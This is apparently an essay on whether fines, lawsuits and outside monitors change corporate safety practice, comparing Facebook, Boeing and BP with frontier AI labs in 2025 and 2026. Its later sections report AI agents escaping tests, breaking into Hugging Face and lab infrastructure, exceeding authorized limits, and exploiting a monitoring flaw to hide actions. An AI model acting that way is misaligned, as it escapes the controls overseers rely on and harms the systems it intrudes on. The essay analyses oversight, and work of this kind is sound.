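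The program passed its reviews. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook hired, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned from a newspaper that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a quiz app. The public learned how much data was involved in 2018, when journalists published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people's data might have been obtained.

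In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had broken the order. This was far more than any earlier privacy penalty, but only about a month of the company's revenue. The share price rose on the day the news leaked, presumably because investors had feared worse.

The new order went further, requiring Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and to set up an independent privacy committee on its board. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and could face criminal liability for a false statement. The assessor could no longer rely mainly on what managers said and had to do its own testing.

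Meta's privacy spending rose after the order. The company said in 2025 that it had put more than $8 billion into its privacy program since 2019, and that the number of product, engineering and operations staff working mainly on privacy had grown from a few hundred to more than 3,000. These are Meta's own figures, and they measure effort. Nobody has a good measure of how much better protected its users are, or of what Meta would have spent without the order, since European privacy law was also getting stricter.

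The outside assessor brought in under the order provides better evidence. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Meta's program. It also accused Meta of breaking the 2019 order. Meta denied this and called the FTC's move a political stunt. In 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to let AI make up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta said people would still handle new and complicated issues.

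The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and if it brings a case, an order like one of these is a likely result. The 2012 order would be a poor model because Facebook's assessor under it reported no serious problem while one was under way. This could happen even more easily at a lab, where an assessor might read a containment policy without checking any logs.

### Boeing's agreement with prosecutors

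Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its pilots had misled regulators about the software. In January 2021, the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with a $2.5 billion settlement.

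Most of that money was compensation for airlines and victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than one day of Boeing's revenue in 2018. It matched prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots, so it would deter only a company that expected to be caught every time. Regulators had also grounded the Max for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion and must have frightened its managers much more than the penalty did.

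Boeing promised to strengthen its program for preventing fraud and to report on its progress. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they believed the misconduct was limited to a few people. The only person they charged was one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 Max flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel at Boeing's factory, and the company had no record of the job. Federal aviation officials then audited the production line, and Boeing reportedly failed 33 of 89 checks.

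In May 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to build and enforce an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing disagreed but later accepted a plea deal that included an independent monitor. A judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors then settled for a new agreement under which Boeing would hire a compliance consultant, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

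The missing bolts don't prove that the 2021 penalty failed, since the agreement was about deceiving regulators and contained little about how to build aircraft. The more useful lesson is that for three years the main account of Boeing's progress came from Boeing, and that changed only when investigators went into the factory after an accident.

The aviation regulator also took a different kind of action in response to the panel. It refused to let Boeing build more than 38 of the aircraft a month until quality improved, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 after its own inspectors had reviewed the production line. Boeing could increase its sales only by satisfying inspectors who could examine the factory themselves. A similar rule for a lab might limit how many agents it could run in hacking tests until an outsider had checked how they were contained.

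### Which part of a penalty matters most

| Case | Would a violation come to light? | Money | Outside check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases about unsafe workplaces | Only if inspectors came | At least $40,000 | Government inspectors | 73% fewer violations nearby |
| Paper mills | Usually, through monthly reports | $48,000 on average | About one inspection a year | About two-thirds fewer violations |
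| Haifa day-care centers | Always | About $2.70 | Staff on the spot | Twice as much lateness |
| Facebook, 2012 order | Not reliably | None | Assessor the company hired | $5 billion penalty for breaking the order |
| Boeing, 2021 agreement | Not reliably | $243.6 million criminal penalty | No independent monitor | Prosecutors found a breach |

The size of the penalty explains little of how these firms responded. The mills responded to fines that were trivial for them, but Boeing allegedly broke an agreement that had cost it thousands of times as much. The comparison is rough, because the mills' managers only had to keep a few measured discharges under a limit, while Boeing had to change how a huge company behaved. The size of the fine does matter when a precaution is expensive. A lab would not give up a $200 million release to avoid a $48,000 fine, however tough its regulator seemed.

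A penalty can do little without some chance of detection, though even certain detection is not enough, as the Haifa parents showed. The labs differ most from the successful cases in detection, since both OpenAI and Anthropic at first missed intrusions by their own agents.

Publicity spreads the effect of a penalty to other firms at almost no cost, but Johnson's results suggest that it works only if someone with power over the company cares. A regulator must also have found a violation to publicize.

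Outside monitoring therefore looks like the most important part for frontier labs, provided the monitor does its own testing. The randomized inspections support this, as do the mills, whose reports were credible partly because inspectors checked them. Facebook's first assessor is the main evidence against it. None of these cases involved a monitor without penalties behind it, so they do not show that a lab would fix the problems a monitor found if it faced no penalty for ignoring them.

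### From common accidents to rare disasters

All the studies that found a clear effect counted frequent events. With hundreds of workplaces and many injuries each year, a researcher can detect a 9% change. Catastrophes caused by AI agents would be far too rare for researchers to detect a change that small.

Suppose five labs each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and a new penalty cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a disaster at any of them would be 61% without the penalty and 78% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the penalty had worked, even though it had halved the risk.

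The labs would have the same trouble learning from experience. A mill's manager sees fines at neighboring mills and adjusts within a year, but a lab might go decades without seeing anyone penalized for a catastrophe. The studies also contain almost no evidence on how a company behaves when it lacks the assets to pay the damages it would owe.

Weil's proposal to penalize smaller failures instead depends on choosing the right ones. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, even though preventing falls and cuts has little to do with preventing explosions.

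OSHA fined BP about $21 million, a record at the time, for the explosion, which killed 15 people, and BP agreed to fix the hazards. Four years later, inspectors returned and found that BP had not fixed many of them, and OSHA proposed another $87 million in fines. The first fine had not been enough to get all the agreed repairs done, and the public knows this only because of the follow-up inspection.

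At a refinery, how often flammable material escapes from the equipment is a better warning sign than cuts and falls, because explosions start with such leaks. The closest equivalent at a lab is probably how often AI agents get out of a test and how long they run before anyone notices. The results from mills and factories give some reason to expect that penalties and inspections could reduce both, if outsiders could see the figures. Whether that would also make a catastrophe less likely depends on whether one would start with an escaped agent, and studies of other industries can't show that.

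## What has changed safety practice at AI labs so far

No court has yet ordered a frontier lab to change how it tests its models, and no regulator appears to have fined one over an escaped agent. Labs still changed their safety practices substantially in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the most likely cause of each change and how well the evidence supports it.

| Date | Change | Likeliest cause | Evidence for that cause |
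|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without comparable ones | Competition | Strong: the clause gives this reason |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Lawsuit | Strong: it announced them a week after the *Raine* suit |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Lawsuits and regulators | Moderate: pressure came from several directions at once |
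| From January 2026 | Labs publish frameworks with the contents SB 53 requires | Statute | Strong for the documents, weak for what staff do |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition | Strong: the new policy ties pausing to its lead over rivals |
| By July 20, 2026 | OpenAI suspends internal access to a model built for long tasks | Incident | Strong: nobody had sued over its agents |
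| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and extends its monitoring | Incident | Moderate: Congress and regulators were already watching |
| August 2026 | Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses risky training environments | Incident | Moderate, for the same reason |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again, then cuts internet access during frontier training | Incident | Strong for the internet ban, moderate for the pause |
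| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Moderate: it rests on a press report |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic gives METR staff nearly the access of employees | Incidents | Weak: Anthropic also gains a reputation for openness |
| November 2026 | OpenAI agrees to host four outside assessors | Competition with Anthropic | Moderate: its chief executive was matching a rival's pledge |

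Most of these judgments depend on timing and on the labs' own accounts. Labs would rather say they paused out of caution than because of legal concerns, so their stated reasons probably understate the role of the law.

### Pauses that no court ordered

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. The suspension was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI admitted to the next day.

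The Hugging Face attack led to a much bigger interruption. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

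OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack and early evidence that Astra, the company's next model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI was also rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

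The changes that outlasted the pause matter more. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on models in internal use and on its main training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert.

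OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the attack.

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI now trains its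 frontier models with no internet access, and says it will keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This looks like a costly decision made for safety, although OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only that month, so waiting may have cost it less than at another time.

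Anthropic reacted similarly to its own models' break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, it said that it had halted hacking evaluations run by outside companies and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. California has sued OpenAI but not Anthropic, yet both labs responded in similar ways, which suggests that the incidents mattered more than any particular lawsuit.

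But both labs were under legal pressure. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission, and the FTC began its investigation that summer. Any competent lawyer would have warned them that a second attack would look far worse in court than the first. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop its agents, which had broken into OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure as well as Hugging Face.

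Outsiders may never be able to separate these causes. If OpenAI's lawyers recommended the August pause, attorney-client privilege would normally protect their advice even from a plaintiff who obtained the company's other internal messages.

### Letting outside evaluators in

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for evaluators from outside organizations to work inside the labs, and he committed Anthropic to hosting some. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also host outside evaluators and give them "employee-like access."

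Anthropic has come fairly close to what Amodei described. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

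METR is not allowed to see customer data, details of the models' architecture or legally privileged information. If Anthropic's lawyers directed the investigation of a serious incident, as lawyers often do after a data breach, privilege might keep the results from METR. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary widely by organization. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as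 deception.

None of the four assessors seems to have the access an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual researchers and choose which staff they speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. This is a serious limitation because the first written signs of trouble at a lab are likely to appear in its internal chat.

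OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and is one of three safety employees the company has since fired.

The timing again makes the cause uncertain. OpenAI announced the program on the day California sued it, but the lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, which must have taken weeks to negotiate, and Transluce had published its own agreement three days earlier. However, California had served its subpoena on September 30, so OpenAI had plenty of time to see that it might soon need to show a judge it was cooperating with outsiders.

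The labs were also working with outside evaluators long before any of this. OpenAI has given outside groups early access to its models since GPT-4. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, using unpublished documents and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Incidents and competition seem to have sped up a practice that was already growing.

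### The White House Accord

OpenAI links its assessor program to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety.

The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no fine or court order to comply. NDTV Profit reports that Trump described it as "morally binding," which in practice leaves enforcement to public opinion and the president's influence over the companies. That influence could be considerable, since the federal government is a large customer and can make business harder for a company it dislikes, but it could disappear whenever the president loses interest.

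The Accord could still have an indirect legal effect, because the FTC or a state could sue a lab for deception if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had reviewed its tests. But a lab that never hired an auditor, and never claimed to, would be safe from such a suit.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds it plausible that OpenAI's program satisfies the Accord. He worries that the company cites the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of September 12. The Accord, a vague promise made jointly with rivals, may have given OpenAI a way out of that specific pledge, which it had made alone. He also thinks the program deserves credit because nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one.

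### Controls for children after the chatbot deaths

Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on products. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on September 2, 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company, and released them on September 29. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate which users are under 18, so it could apply stricter settings to them.

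Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and that December the company announced a separate model for teenagers. On October 29, 2025, five months after a judge let most of the *Garcia* case proceed, it went further and said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took effect by November 25.

AI companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban, and the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. But the lawsuits generated much of the news coverage that regulators and senators were responding to, so they deserve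 a good part of the credit even where they weren't the immediate cause.

No court had found either company liable when it made these changes. The threat of damages and bad publicity prompted them, much as the economic theory of deterrence predicts. Meta, which was not a defendant in either case, suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before a trial in New Mexico over child safety on its platforms.

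These examples are weaker evidence about internal safety. Parents and journalists can check within minutes whether ChatGPT has parental controls, but not how OpenAI contains an agent. The controls also cost the companies relatively little. Under-18s reportedly made up less than a tenth of Character.AI's users, whereas OpenAI's monitoring adds a fifth to the computing it covers. A bereaved family also has a stronger reason to sue than a software company that does business with the whole industry.

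### Frameworks that the law now requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act have changed what labs publish, although many labs already had safety policies. In February 2025, seven months before California passed its law, METR listed the safety policies of eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the eight had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish a safety policy.

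The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simple way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* clearly shows the influence of both laws. Its section on responding to a "critical safety incident", a term from SB 53, covers detection, triage, investigation and external reporting. The framework also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four major risks that developers must address under the EU code.

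OpenAI had apparently published this framework by May 2026, when its staff first noticed agents using the message board. By the company's own account, that warning still did not reach the leaders who needed it. Either staff did not follow the written procedure for triaging incidents, or they didn't think they had seen an incident.

In late 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores provide a baseline for judging SB 53, which had not yet taken effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the assessment since.

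When a lab is accused of not following its own safety framework, unclear wording in the framework can protect it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to the company's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently over long periods. California has not announced any action over the allegation.

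### Promises the labs have weakened

Anthropic was the first lab to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. It promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that Semafor described as easing safety restrictions to avoid slowing development. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

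Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this. If a careful lab stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful system, and the world may be no safer. But at least three labs have now left themselves room to relax their safeguards on such grounds. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind's framework says the lab's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. If each lab may relax its safeguards when another does, one reckless competitor could give all of them grounds to do so.

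SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change, but it does not stop a developer from weakening its own framework.

Still, Anthropic paused some of its riskiest training for several weeks that August, six months after it had weakened its commitment to pause. OpenAI stopped training twice while its own escape clause was in place. A lab's promises are evidently an imperfect guide to what it will do, since it may do more or less than it promised.

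### Do labs change only when someone makes them?

The pauses of August and September delayed important research at two of the world's most competitive companies, although nobody had fined either company or obtained a court order against it. This contradicts the argument, made by some advocates of legal pressure, that nothing inside a lab will change without binding penalties.

Some changes in safety practice came before labs had much reason to fear a legal penalty. Anthropic wrote its first safety policy two years before any state passed a frontier safety law, and OpenAI suspended access to its long-task model when nobody had sued a lab over an escaped agent. The threat of a penalty may have been enough to prompt other changes, and their timing is consistent with that. But if the two earlier changes also count as responses to legal threats, it is hard to see what evidence could show that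 a change was not caused by them.

The months before the attack are better evidence for the advocates. OpenAI's staff had several warnings between May and early July, but the evaluations continued. The California Attorney General alleges that this reflected a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. After July 21, when the public knew about the attack, OpenAI accepted two weeks without its most important training, whereas similar warnings had led only to a quick repair while they were private.

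Publicity and the threat of legal action came at the same time, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Perhaps the leaders who ordered the August pause would have paused in June if anyone had told them about the message board. In that case, OpenAI's problem was poor internal communication, which a lawsuit might or might not improve.

Some evidence supports a more modest claim, that labs do make changes voluntarily but the changes don't last or spread unless there are penalties behind them. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years. Altman's promise of employee-like access had shrunk within about two months. OpenAI ended its pauses when it decided that its repairs were good enough. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says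 it has fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

The pauses also did not spread across the whole industry. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry did not need to slow down. No other lab appears to have adopted OpenAI's rule that staff must stop a test if they can't explain an alert within 30 minutes. Only Anthropic is known to give an outside evaluator nearly the same access as its own staff have.

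Outside evaluation is the best example of a safety practice that labs have kept up with hardly any legal compulsion. It has lasted more than three years and become more intrusive. It also costs far less than stopping a training run, and labs can use a good review in their marketing. The promises that labs have abandoned or narrowed are mostly those that would have slowed them down or reduced their control over information.

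By that reasoning, OpenAI's new monitoring is at risk. A lab that spends $500 million a year running the models it monitors would pay about $100 million a year for the monitoring, whether or not anything went wrong. It would save that money by quietly monitoring less. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove about 100 violations a year for the fines to outweigh the saving.

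The modest claim also depends on changes lasting longer when penalties back them, which isn't guaranteed. Among the paper mills, the effect of a fine faded considerably by the second year. Five months is too short to tell whether the labs' voluntary changes will fade faster.

If California's lawsuit wins the injunction the state is seeking, OpenAI will have to keep monitoring its agents and securing its test environments, while Anthropic, Google and Meta will remain free to cut back on such measures. An outside evaluator with access to several labs could then test whether the other labs' safeguards decline once a rival pulls ahead. Until someone can make that comparison, the public will mostly have to rely on the labs' own statements about whether the measures of summer 2026 are still in place.
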